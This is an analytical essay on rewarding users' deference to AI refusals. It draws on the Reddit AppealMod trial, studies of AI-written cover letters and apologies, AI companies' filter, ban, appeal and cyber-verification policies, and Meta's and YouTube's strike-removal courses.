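The system inferred health and psychological conditions, which users often mention outright, with about 89% accuracy, but personality and emotional state with only 61%. A thank-you or an apology would probably affect the score mainly through the less accurate inference about personality and emotional state. GPT-4o wrote the test histories to reflect each profile, and nobody in them was trying to appear calmer or kinder than they were.

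### The missing experiment

None of these studies offered anyone a reward for taking a refusal well. An experiment that did would need participants who really wanted something from a chatbot, and a way to find out what they meant to do with it.

A laboratory version could put participants in pairs and give each pair some money. One member asks a chatbot for a code that can either increase the money for both or take the partner's share. Before the conversation, that person privately commits to one of these uses, so the researchers know everyone's intentions, including those of people who never get the code. Participants choose for themselves and keep what they win, so their motives are real, unlike those in the roles Zheng and colleagues assigned.

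The chatbot refuses everyone's first request in the same words, since different wording could change the reactions. Anyone who accepts the refusal graciously has a better chance of getting the code on a second attempt, but the researchers tell only half the participants about this rule. They tell the other half about a different rule that also applies to everyone, such as a small bonus for longer messages, so that both halves know the system is scoring them.

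The researchers then compare how often people with good and bad intentions say thanks in each half. A gap among those who don't know about the reward would show that thanks carries information about intentions. The theory predicts that this gap will shrink or disappear among those who do know. If neither half shows a gap, thanks carried no such information and there was no reason to reward it.

The experiment needs more participants when the natural gap between well-meaning and ill-meaning participants is smaller. If 40% of well-meaning and 10% of ill-meaning participants would give thanks without knowing about the reward, and 80% of both groups would once they knew, about 230 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the natural rates were 40% and 30%, the experiment would need about 2,400. Both figures assume half of the participants mean harm. If only 5% did,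 as in the earlier example, detecting the smaller change would take about 12,000.

The closest existing experiment, in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), was about work rather than refusals. Some online workers were told that an AI would evaluate them, and others that humans would. Those who expected an AI produced more, but the quality was lower for a given amount of work. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including chatbots. Rewarding deference might similarly lead users to give thanks more often but mean it less, although the workers were responding to who judged them, not to a published scoring rule.

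Some participants might give thanks only because they guessed what the researchers were studying. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which told one group that its writing would be checked for signs of AI, handled this risk by describing the study more broadly and asking people afterward what they thought it was about. The same precautions would work here. The experiment should also run for several rounds, because people may need practice before they exploit a rule, as players did in Feltovich and colleagues' signaling games.

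A chatbot company could run a version of the experiment with real users, but it should not reward thanks with answers to dangerous questions. It could instead offer a higher usage limit and check whether thanks predicted later violations. This would reveal less about determined fraudsters, who might not care about usage limits. The company would also miss any violations its filters failed to detect.

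In either version, the researchers could also have the chatbot refuse some plainly harmless requests and count how many people objected. If fewer of those who knew about the reward objected, that would mean well-meaning users were learning from it to put up with the system's errors.

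## Field experiments on appeals that demand effort

A field experiment on Reddit studied users who had lost the right to post and so had something to gain from showing regret. It required some of them to put effort into their appeals.

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities and can ban members who break the rules. A banned user can appeal by replying to the ban message with a single sentence, but the moderator then has to look through the user's history, ask questions and reach a decision. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) call this an effort asymmetry in *AppealMod*. Moderators told them that they were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologized or took the trouble to explain, and less likely if the user blamed them. One had asked users for appeals of at least 200 words, as a possible sign of good faith. These moderators were therefore already rewarding displays of deference,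 and some wanted the displays to take more work.

### Five minutes of work

Atreja and colleagues built a bot that answers each appeal with a link to a form. Moderators don't see the appeal or any further messages from the user until the user completes the form.

On the form, users first copy out the reason for their ban. They then describe what they did and what led to it, say what steps they will take to avoid doing it again, and explain in their own words the rule they broke. Finally, they read five comments and choose which ones the community should allow. All five contain offensive language, but the two that the moderators accept use it while giving someone advice, so users can't pick them out just by looking for swear words. Once a user finishes, the bot sends the appeal and the answers to a moderator, who makes the decision.

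The trial ran from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with over 29 million members. The researchers randomly assigned 880 users who appealed permanent bans either to the form or to the usual process, without telling them about the experiment.

| | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals among those they saw | 58 (13.24%) | 5 (3.8%) |
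| Appeals they answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals they granted | 48 | 42 |

An appeal counted as toxic if an automated tool rated it at least 70% likely to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Only 30% of users finished the form, although it typically took less than five minutes. Moderators had far fewer appeals to read but lifted almost as many bans. About a third of the appeals they saw succeeded, compared with 11% under the usual process.

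The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for the form's effect on the rate of successful appeals runs from a drop of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. A drop of 5.5 points would mean that half of the users who would have succeeded without the form failed because of it. The trial makes a loss that large unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

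### Why some users finished and others gave up

In Spence's model, education separates workers because it is harder for the less able ones. The form probably took repentant and unrepentant users about the same time, but the repentant ones had more to gain from completing it. Someone who wanted to post photos again had a good reason to answer questions about the rules, while someone who replied to a ban only to insult the moderators had little reason to. Atreja and colleagues add that users with a legitimate appeal wasted little effort, since moderators would have asked them for much of the same information anyway.

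The results fit this explanation. Among users whose first message was toxic, 8.7% finished the form, compared with 32.7% of the others. The researchers also used 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from the wording of a user's first message, how likely moderators were to grant the appeal. Users wrote that message before they saw the form. In the researchers' regression, the probability of finishing was 26% for a user with almost no predicted chance of success and 66% for a user with an even chance.

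These predictions are based on moderators' past decisions, which favored users who apologized. The users who finished were therefore more likely to have written the kind of message that moderators like, whether or not they meant it. Atreja and colleagues go further and describe the users who gave up as either insincere or toxic. But of the 311 who gave up, 259 had sent a first message that the tool did not mark as toxic, and the trial did not establish why they left. The researchers also suggest that some were spam bots and that others may have struggled with a form in English.

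If a chatbot asked users to fill in a form after refusing their requests, the form might sort them less well than the one on r/pics did. The r/pics form mostly removed people who did not much want to come back, but the users who most worry a chatbot's operator may want an answer badly enough to spend five minutes filling one in.

The form also leaves little room to argue that the ban was wrong, because it asks users which rule they broke and how they will avoid repeating what they did. Moderators told the researchers that talking to a banned user sometimes showed them that they had made a mistake, such as missing a joke. The user could explain the joke in one of the text boxes, but the questions assume that the user broke a rule. Atreja and colleagues do not report how wrongly banned users fared. A nurse whose work question a chatbot had wrongly refused would have the same difficulty with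 a form that asked what they would do differently next time.

### Regret in a text box

Atreja and colleagues used open questions partly because they expected regret to be "more difficult to forge" in a text box than in a list of options. This is plausible, since anyone can tick a box marked "I regret my behavior." But writing a convincing paragraph is also more work for people who do regret what they did, and someone practiced at making excuses may write a more convincing one than they do.

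A moderator of another community, r/politicalhumor, warned that once enough people had been through an automated decision system, others would figure out its criteria and moderators would start getting a "planned response." AppealMod leaves the decision to a person, but it asks everyone the same questions, so users could still prepare for them. They had little chance to do so during a four-month trial in one community, where half of those who appealed never saw the form. If a whole platform used the same form for years, model answers would probably be easy to find.

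The trial did not measure whether anyone's regret was sincere. The best indirect evidence is that moderators did not ban any of the 90 reinstated users again during the trial. That is encouraging, but no user had more than four months in which to reoffend, and those reinstated near the end had much less. Neither group had any repeat bans, so the result does not show that the form selected better-behaved users than the usual process did.

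The form could still be useful when users fake regret. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who finished wrote that they did not know why they had lost access, so the researchers added a step in which users copy out the reason. A user who looks up a rule to explain it has learned the rule, even if they don't regret breaking it. Moderators care whether users know the rules, so this counts as improvement rather than gaming.

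Moderators may need only for a user to know the guidelines and agree to follow them. One explained that this is enough for the user to return, and that anyone who went back to their old behavior would get another ban. Moderators can believe a doubtful apology because they will see what the user posts next. A chatbot's operator rarely sees what the user does next, and can't take an answer back.

### What happened to cover letters

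The trial ended about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Today, a banned user could paste the questions into a chatbot and get a thoughtful apology within seconds. Two studies of hiring examine what happens when a kind of writing that used to take effort becomes easy.

Both studies use data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job description. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analyzes 5.8 million applications submitted between January and September 2023 for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. It measures how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing keywords in the letter and the job description.

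Before the button existed, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a 17% higher chance of getting the job. Using the button raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access to it, which narrowed the gap between them and the careful writers. Few users put much work into the AI-written letters, and they sent more than three quarters of them within a minute of clicking the button.

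Employers soon paid less attention to tailoring. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened more among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among those who had not (29%), perhaps because the experienced employers noticed that the letters had changed.

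The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the rest. Some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, which Cui and colleagues could not observe. Even so, people who wrote their own letters probably got less credit for doing so, because employers could not reliably tell which applicants had.

The 52% figure is based on a comparison of the whole market before and after the launch, with no similar market without the tool as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the button may not have caused the whole decline. This matters less for appeals, where the question is how they change when text becomes easy to produce, whichever program writes it.

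### The effort that employers could no longer see

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) helps explain why employers lost interest. They studied coding jobs on the same site from 2021 to 2024 and had an AI model score each letter, mainly on how well it engaged with the specific job. They also measured how long applicants took to apply after first clicking on the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

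In that period, applicants who spent longer on their applications wrote more tailored letters, and the same person wrote a more tailored letter when they took more time. Among hired applicants, those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see how long an applicant had spent, but they could get some idea of it from the letter.

By 2024, better letters no longer predicted better results, although more time spent on the application still did. Among letters written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores. So effort was still informative about the applicant, but employers could no longer infer that effort from the letter.

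Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. By 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. Over the same period, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in the applicant's reputation score rose from about $28 to $46.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market before ChatGPT using Spence's theory, with tailored letters in place of education. When they simulated the same market with letters that carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they got less work once employers had to choose largely on price.

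The simulation assumed that letters no longer conveyed any information, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so the real change was probably smaller. The researchers also could not test ability directly, so they used the model to infer it from how people bid and how long they spent on an application.

The market overall would change little. In the simulation, average pay fell by 5% and the total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by 1%. Cui and colleagues likewise found no clear change in pay or in the share of jobs filled in the months after the launch. An operator who watched only the overall figures could therefore miss a change in who was being accepted.

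### Why employers turned to work histories

As employers gave less weight to letters, they gave more to applicants' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%, which fits the rise in Galdin and Silbert's estimates. The reputation score reflects reviews from clients who paid for earlier jobs, so a freelancer can't produce a good score instantly.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability between freelancers. Employers were therefore replacing a signal that had been informative with one that was harder to fake but told them much less about ability. Cui and colleagues point out that the change may also favor established freelancers over newcomers, because writing an unusually careful letter is no longer a good way for a talented beginner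 with no reviews to stand out.

### From cover letters to apologies

Neither hiring study involved remorse, so applying the results to appeals is an inference. Employers want to know whether someone can do a job and moderators want to know whether someone will behave, but both have relied on writing as evidence of something they can't observe. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term "mental proof" for actions that let people demonstrate private facts such as their intentions, values and knowledge. They argue that AI can make it harder for people who don't trust each other to cooperate by making some of these actions too easy.

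If the comparison holds, AppealMod would probably still screen out some users. Someone who only wants to insult a moderator has little reason to open the form, even if a chatbot would fill it in. But someone who wants to return to cause more trouble could now finish it with almost no effort, so the answers would be weaker evidence of regret. Moderators might also lose much of the time they had saved. If 60% of the users in the trial had finished the form and the same 42 had deserved to return, moderators would have had 265 appeals to read instead of 131, and about one in six would have been worth granting.

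Moderators might learn to recognize AI-written apologies. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzes nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 admissions cycle, most applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the program prohibited it. Applicants who submitted such essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants who did not. In an experiment, admissions officers often recognized AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed an AI had written.

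Other readers seem less suspicious. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite widespread AI use. Admissions officers may do better because they read many essays on similar questions. Moderators who read hundreds of answers to the same form might also learn to spot AI writing, but they could mistake a stiff, carefully worded apology for a chatbot's.

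Correctly guessing that a chatbot helped write an apology may not do much to show whether the sender is sorry, because a person who is sorry can also ask a chatbot for help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) finds that people treat messages labeled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The messages in the study included thanks and apologies.

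A New Zealand judge took a similar view in February 2026, when sentencing a woman for arson and other offenses. After reading her two apology letters, Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to write a letter expressing remorse and saw that hers were AI-generated with minor changes. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology letters* quotes him as saying that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in judging whether remorse is genuine. He reduced her sentence by 5% for remorse, half of what her lawyer had requested.

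Gilbert did not hold the use of AI against her, saying that some people are better with words than others. Her lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words by themselves, and the prosecutor accepted that using AI did not mean she felt no remorse, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. The letters were just no longer useful as evidence of remorse. It is fairer for a moderator or a chatbot's operator to treat AI-written apologies this way than as a bad sign, which would penalize people who write in a second language.

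Sincere users might respond by working harder. In the theoretical model of *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), people can buy AI output instead of making an effort. When AI is cheap, the least able people buy everything they submit, while the most able buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, have to work harder than before to stand out. Sincere users filling in an appeal form might similarly feel they have to add personal details or write more. The form would then demand more effort from them and less from insincere users. If AI became cheap enough to use for imitating the personal details too, the extra work might not help sincere users.

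Moderators could instead rely more on records, as the employers did. The r/pics moderators already checked how long users had been on Reddit and how they behaved in other communities, and the form did not replace those checks. A chatbot's operator could look at a user's past conversations, but users can pad these with pleasant messages, while a freelancer's reviews have to come from paying clients.

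A community could test how well an effortful apology still predicts good behavior by repeating the trial and following users for longer. It would lift some bans at random, both among users who finished the form and among those who gave up, and compare how often each group broke the rules over the next year. If those who finished behaved no better, the form would save moderators time but not help them decide whom to trust. A forum can take this risk with minor offenses because it can ban people again, but a chatbot's operator could not responsibly give out dangerous answers at random to run the same test.

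## What AI companies are known to do

AI companies deal with far more users than a Reddit moderator, who can read an apology and judge it. The companies' published rules for restoring a user's standing rely mostly on waiting, a cleaner record, outside proof and appeals to staff, and do not mention courtesy. Some of these rules may still favor users who give in to a refusal, because repeated requests can look like repeated violations.

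### Restrictions that end after a quiet period

Anthropic applies more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and may lift the filters after a period with few or no violations. It does not publish how long that period is or how many violations count as few. Users do not have to apologize or agree that the earlier refusals were right.

A fraudster can therefore get rid of the filters by not asking for phishing emails for a while, and then start asking again. If the system rewarded thanks instead, the fraudster could keep asking the whole time.

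The rule could be harder on an honest user whose work looks dangerous. A more sensitive filter makes more mistakes, and those mistakes might count as new violations. Suppose a nurse asks 100 work questions a week, and the company removes the enhanced filters after a week with fewer than three flags. If the ordinary filter wrongly flags 1% of the questions and the enhanced one flags 5%, the nurse would have a 92% chance of passing each week under the ordinary filter but only a 12% chance under the enhanced one. The restriction would last more than eight weeks on average. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may check flags before counting them. But under any rule like this, the nurse could shorten the wait by asking fewer questions, so a record with few flags partly reflects how readily people give up.

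OpenAI has described something closer to a running estimate of an account's standing. Around the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained in a help page that many recent, potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology could trigger extra automated checks. For two of the models, the checks could then apply to every request from the account, whatever the subject, and could delay or block answers. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. Clicking thumbs-down did not lift them, but a user in a hurry could switch to a less capable model without them.

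OpenAI's wording suggests that it counted only the risky requests. If so, 20 thank-yous would have no effect, whereas they would under Hu, Dong and Huang's history score. Dropping a request might have helped, however. OpenAI advised users whose permitted requests were blocked to try again with a narrower one, but if its systems flagged the second version too, following that advice could have prolonged the checks.

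A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer describes checks on whole accounts. OpenAI may have ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

OpenAI gives more detail to developers who build products on its models. According to its *Safety checks*, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can also attach an identifier to each of their own users, so OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole organization. It may delay that person's answers while it runs checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, which it says it cannot currently undo. The blocked user can't regain access by waiting or showing remorse but might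 by opening a new account, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent that.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access for suspicious cybersecurity activity. Developers can wait seven days or ask support to restore access sooner.

### Notes that make ChatGPT more careful

OpenAI's safety summaries are notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. When OpenAI announced them in May 2026, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and mental health experts advised on when it should write them and how long ChatGPT should take them into account. OpenAI did not give the length of time in its announcement.

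OpenAI tested the updates on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, using difficult simulated cases that ran across several conversations. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rates in its announcement. If these are relative increases, 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

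ChatGPT may use the summaries to calm a conversation, withhold details or suggest something safer, but OpenAI does not describe giving freer answers to users with a good record. Thanking ChatGPT therefore gains the user no privileges, and someone who means harm would do better to avoid saying anything alarming.

A distressed user also cannot easily undo a note. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and the announcement does not mention a way for users to read or correct the summaries. Turning off memory does not disable safety features that draw on earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The user may have to wait for the note to expire.

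OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. More users in those areas would want a dangerous answer for gain, and they would have more reason than someone in a crisis to work out what triggers a note.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published its ban counts for each half-year since mid-2024, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 updates.

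| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. The two earlier reports mention only violations of its usage policy, while the later ones add its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the totals may not cover the same kinds of ban. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or its reviewers became more generous. It doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken overall, because there were only about 3.5 appeals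 per 100 bans, and someone who runs thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal.

Anthropic's appeal form is for users who feel it has wrongly suspended or terminated their account. This gives them a reason to argue that they did nothing wrong, whereas AppealMod's form asked users which rule they had broken. A good apology might still sway a reviewer at Anthropic, as it did some of Reddit's moderators. But Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, which would leave reviewers little time to judge sincerity.

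OpenAI similarly asks users who appeal a warning or a permanent account closure to explain why they think it was a mistake. Before it bans someone over violence, trained staff review the flagged conversation and any relevant behavior over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI may then ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, which would make it harder to escape a bad record.

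In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, mainly as a precaution in case the models' own welfare matters. Anthropic tells Claude to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks, and not to do it if someone may be at imminent risk. The user can start a new chat immediately, and their other conversations are unaffected. Being more polite might keep a conversation open, but a user whose conversation is ended doesn't have to regain Claude's approval afterward.

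### An apology to Google

In February 2026, Google cut off some users of Antigravity, its AI coding tool, for connecting it to outside software such as OpenClaw. VentureBeat quotes Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, as saying that some of these users had not known this broke the terms of service and that Google would find a way for them to come back.

One user who lost access appealed to Google's support team in a developer forum thread titled *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*. The user apologized twice, promised not to do it again, thanked the team twice and added, "I love the products you're making very much". This is a strategic display, although the user may have meant every word. It may also have been unnecessary, because a reply in the thread said Google was automatically restoring all the affected accounts.

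An appeal process designed for people who have corrected a mistake can fail those who say they never made one. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* complained that the official form offered only a checkbox, with no room to add context. In *Appeal Request*, a user banned that June wrote that they had no access to revoke because they had never given outside software access to the tool. These are individual complaints that Google had not confirmed, and they concern the terms of service rather than dangerous questions.

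### Proof from outside the conversation

A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company began to look at who was asking. This approach is *verification*, which raises a user's standing based on proof from outside the conversation.

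OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software, and a Red tier for advanced work, such as authorized tests of a system's security. Approved users in both tiers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. The identity check includes a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

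Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with a photo ID, a description of their security work and possibly a live selfie. Only organizations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers authorized attacks. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. For Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

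These requirements come much closer to passing Spence's test for an informative signal than saying thanks does. A genuine testing firm already has most of the documents, while a fraudster might need a year to build a convincing fake. But the documents prove people's identity and occupation, not their intentions. A certified tester could still attack a former employer, so Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data for monitoring and can withdraw access at its discretion.

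When Anthropic approves a verified tester, it changes only its cybersecurity safeguards for them, so the tester still faces the usual restrictions on biology. Standing in one topic therefore doesn't carry over to another, as Ellis wanted.

The program also covers customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud or Amazon's cloud services, although access through one Amazon service is limited. Those customers must satisfy Anthropic as well as the company that sells them the service.

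Google chooses partners for its restricted models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to what it calls high-priority defenders, including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, some of its cloud customers and security partners also get access. Google had not published its selection criteria for one of these models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, when it announced the model in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). An organization outside the group would therefore not have known what it had to prove to get access.

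### Who can't get verified

Verification shuts out some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic does not accept digital driver's licenses or temporary paper IDs. An independent researcher who tests systems by attacking them can't join the higher tier at either company without an organization.

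OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, so applicants may never learn why they failed. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing the ID check run by the company Persona but still being ineligible for OpenAI's program. The user also said Anthropic's program had approved them instantly. If so, two companies with much the same purpose reached opposite conclusions about one person, who could not find out which was wrong.

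People can also lose verified status without doing anything. OpenAI acknowledges that it removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the new check had found them ineligible after more than a month of approved use.

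Users also give up privacy. Persona holds the IDs and selfies of Anthropic's users, and OpenAI uses the same company. Monitoring how people use their access requires more records. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A system would have to connect the two conversations to detect the possible attack. OpenAI says its new system can do this without access to sensitive customer data, while Anthropic planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. A standing score would need a similar record for every user, including those who never ask for special access.

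### Which routes invite performance

| Measure | What restores or raises standing | How a user could perform for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's enhanced filters | Time with few or no violations | Stop for a while, then resume |
| OpenAI's account-level checks, as first described | Time with less risky activity | Wait, or spread risky requests out |
| OpenAI's safety summaries | Time, until the note expires; nothing raises standing | Avoid saying anything alarming |
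| OpenAI's seven-day limit for developers | Time, or a request to support | Wait, or persuade support |
| Bans at Anthropic and OpenAI | Human review on appeal | Write whatever might persuade the reviewer |
| Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program | Outside proof and the company's approval | Forge or borrow credentials |
| Google's Antigravity bans | An appeal form and, by one account, automatic restoration | Tick the box, or apologize |
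| Google's Fairwind Program | Selection by Google | Unclear without published criteria |

None of the published rules rewards a display of deference, though an appeal gives users a chance to make one. Waiting is the easiest to fake, since users can do it without changing their minds, and those who are impatient may open another account. It still does some good, because people aren't misusing the system while they wait. Verification is the hardest to fake, but it was designed for professionals. A novelist who wants a phishing email for a story has no accreditation to show, and neither does someone in distress.

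### What outsiders can't see

The companies have reasons to keep their thresholds secret, so outsiders can't tell how many flags trigger a restriction or whether a mistaken flag counts. Outsiders also know little about what the systems look for. The safety report for GPT-5.6, for example, mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations but does not list them. Those patterns could include a user's reaction to a refusal, although there is no evidence that they do.

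A model could also favor deferential users without a rule requiring it, for example by treating friendliness as a sign of good intentions. Outsiders can test for this with scripted conversations, but the results are hard to interpret when they use an ordinary account. If a polite test user gets an answer and a curt one does not, the cause might be the model's response to tone, a more sensitive filter on the curt user's account, or a note from an earlier conversation. The company could separate these causes by running the same conversations with the filters and notes switched off.

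Appeals would be easier to study. A company could report how often appeals succeed when users apologize and when they dispute the ban, without revealing anything about its filters. If apologies worked better for similar violations, its staff would be rewarding deference even though that isn't in the company's rules.

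## What social platforms' records show

Social platforms have published figures that AI companies have not, including how many people accept an offer to clear their record. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube let users do this by taking a short lesson on the rule they broke. On Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and eBay, users earn standing through their contributions or other people's ratings, and those sites' records show some of the ways people distort it.

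### A lesson that removes a strike

When Meta removes a Facebook or Instagram post for breaking its rules, it puts a strike on the user's account, and strikes can lead to restrictions. For a first violation of most policies, the user can either appeal the decision or choose to remove the warning. Users who choose to remove the warning get a short exercise about the policy, and finishing it erases the strike and any restrictions. Meta offers the exercise only once in 12 months and excludes the most severe violations, such as selling high-risk drugs.

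Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) gives figures for the three months from 12 January to 10 April 2025.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opened the notice | Over 7.1 million | Over 730,000 |
| Users who started the exercise | Over 2.6 million | Over 340,000 |
| Users who finished it and lost the strike | Over 2.1 million | Over 290,000 |
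| Survey respondents who said they didn't know the rule | Nearly 50% | Over 44% |
| Survey respondents who said Meta misunderstood their post | Over 35% | Over 36% |

About 2.1 million Facebook users answered the survey, more than 80% of those who started the exercise. If 35% of them said Meta had misunderstood their post, roughly 700,000 people took the exercise while disputing that they had broken the rules. There were about 100,000 more on Instagram. Meta does not say how many of these people finished the exercise, but most probably did, because about as many users completed it as answered the survey.

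Users who took the lesson could have appealed instead. They may have preferred the lesson because completing it was certain to remove the strike, while an appeal might fail. But the lesson does not restore the post, and users can take it only once a year. When Facebook introduced the lesson, initially for creators, it said they could not remove a warning for a second violation within a year. A creator who used the lesson to clear a mistaken warning would therefore be unable to use it again if they broke a rule that year.

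The survey can't show how many of the 700,000 were right. People who have broken a rule may also say that Meta misunderstood them, and Meta has not published how many of these decisions its reviewers would have reversed. Meta also doesn't say whether respondents could pick more than one reason, and the survey leaves out everyone who only appealed or ignored the notice. Still, Meta does not describe the answers as affecting the strike, so users had little to gain by lying, and users trying to please Meta were unlikely to tell it that it was wrong.

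The survey therefore gives Meta some of the information it loses when people don't appeal. Without it, Meta couldn't tell these 700,000 people from users who accepted the decision. A chatbot operator that counted only appeals would likewise mistake users who quietly put up with a wrong refusal for users who agreed with it.

Meta developed the exercise in response to a recommendation from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board had proposed letting users remove or edit private information in a post that Meta had taken down. That would have rewarded users for fixing the problem, whereas the exercise rewards them for working through an explanation of it.

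### What YouTube's 80% measures

YouTube removes a warning after a creator takes a training course, but only if they then go 90 days without violating the same policy. According to YouTube's help page, the 90 days start when the creator finishes the course, so putting off the course delays the warning's removal. A repeat violation during that time can bring a strike, and three strikes within 90 days may end the channel.

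YouTube's course is harder to game than Meta's exercise, but a patient creator could still exploit it. Once the 90 days are over, violating the same policy again brings only another warning and the option of another course, so someone could break a policy about four times a year and take a course each time. YouTube may stop repeat offenders from taking more training, but it does not say after how many violations.

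YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, which announced the course, also reported that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again. That figure describes the one-time warning YouTube introduced in 2019, not the course, which creators could not take until the day of the announcement. If the course works, the share who never reoffend should now be higher than it would have been with a warning alone.

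The 80% doesn't show that the warning worked, either. Some creators would never have broken another rule without it, and others may have stopped uploading. *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Wikipedia in which 18% of banned users broke the rules again. The other 82% can't all be counted as successes, because 30% of banned users left the site completely.

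### Compliance theater

*Compliance theater* means outwardly accepting a rule to get a penalty lifted, without agreeing with the rule or changing one's conduct. The term does not seem to come from research on users. *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "performative compliance", but to describe how some people see platforms' own response to new regulations.

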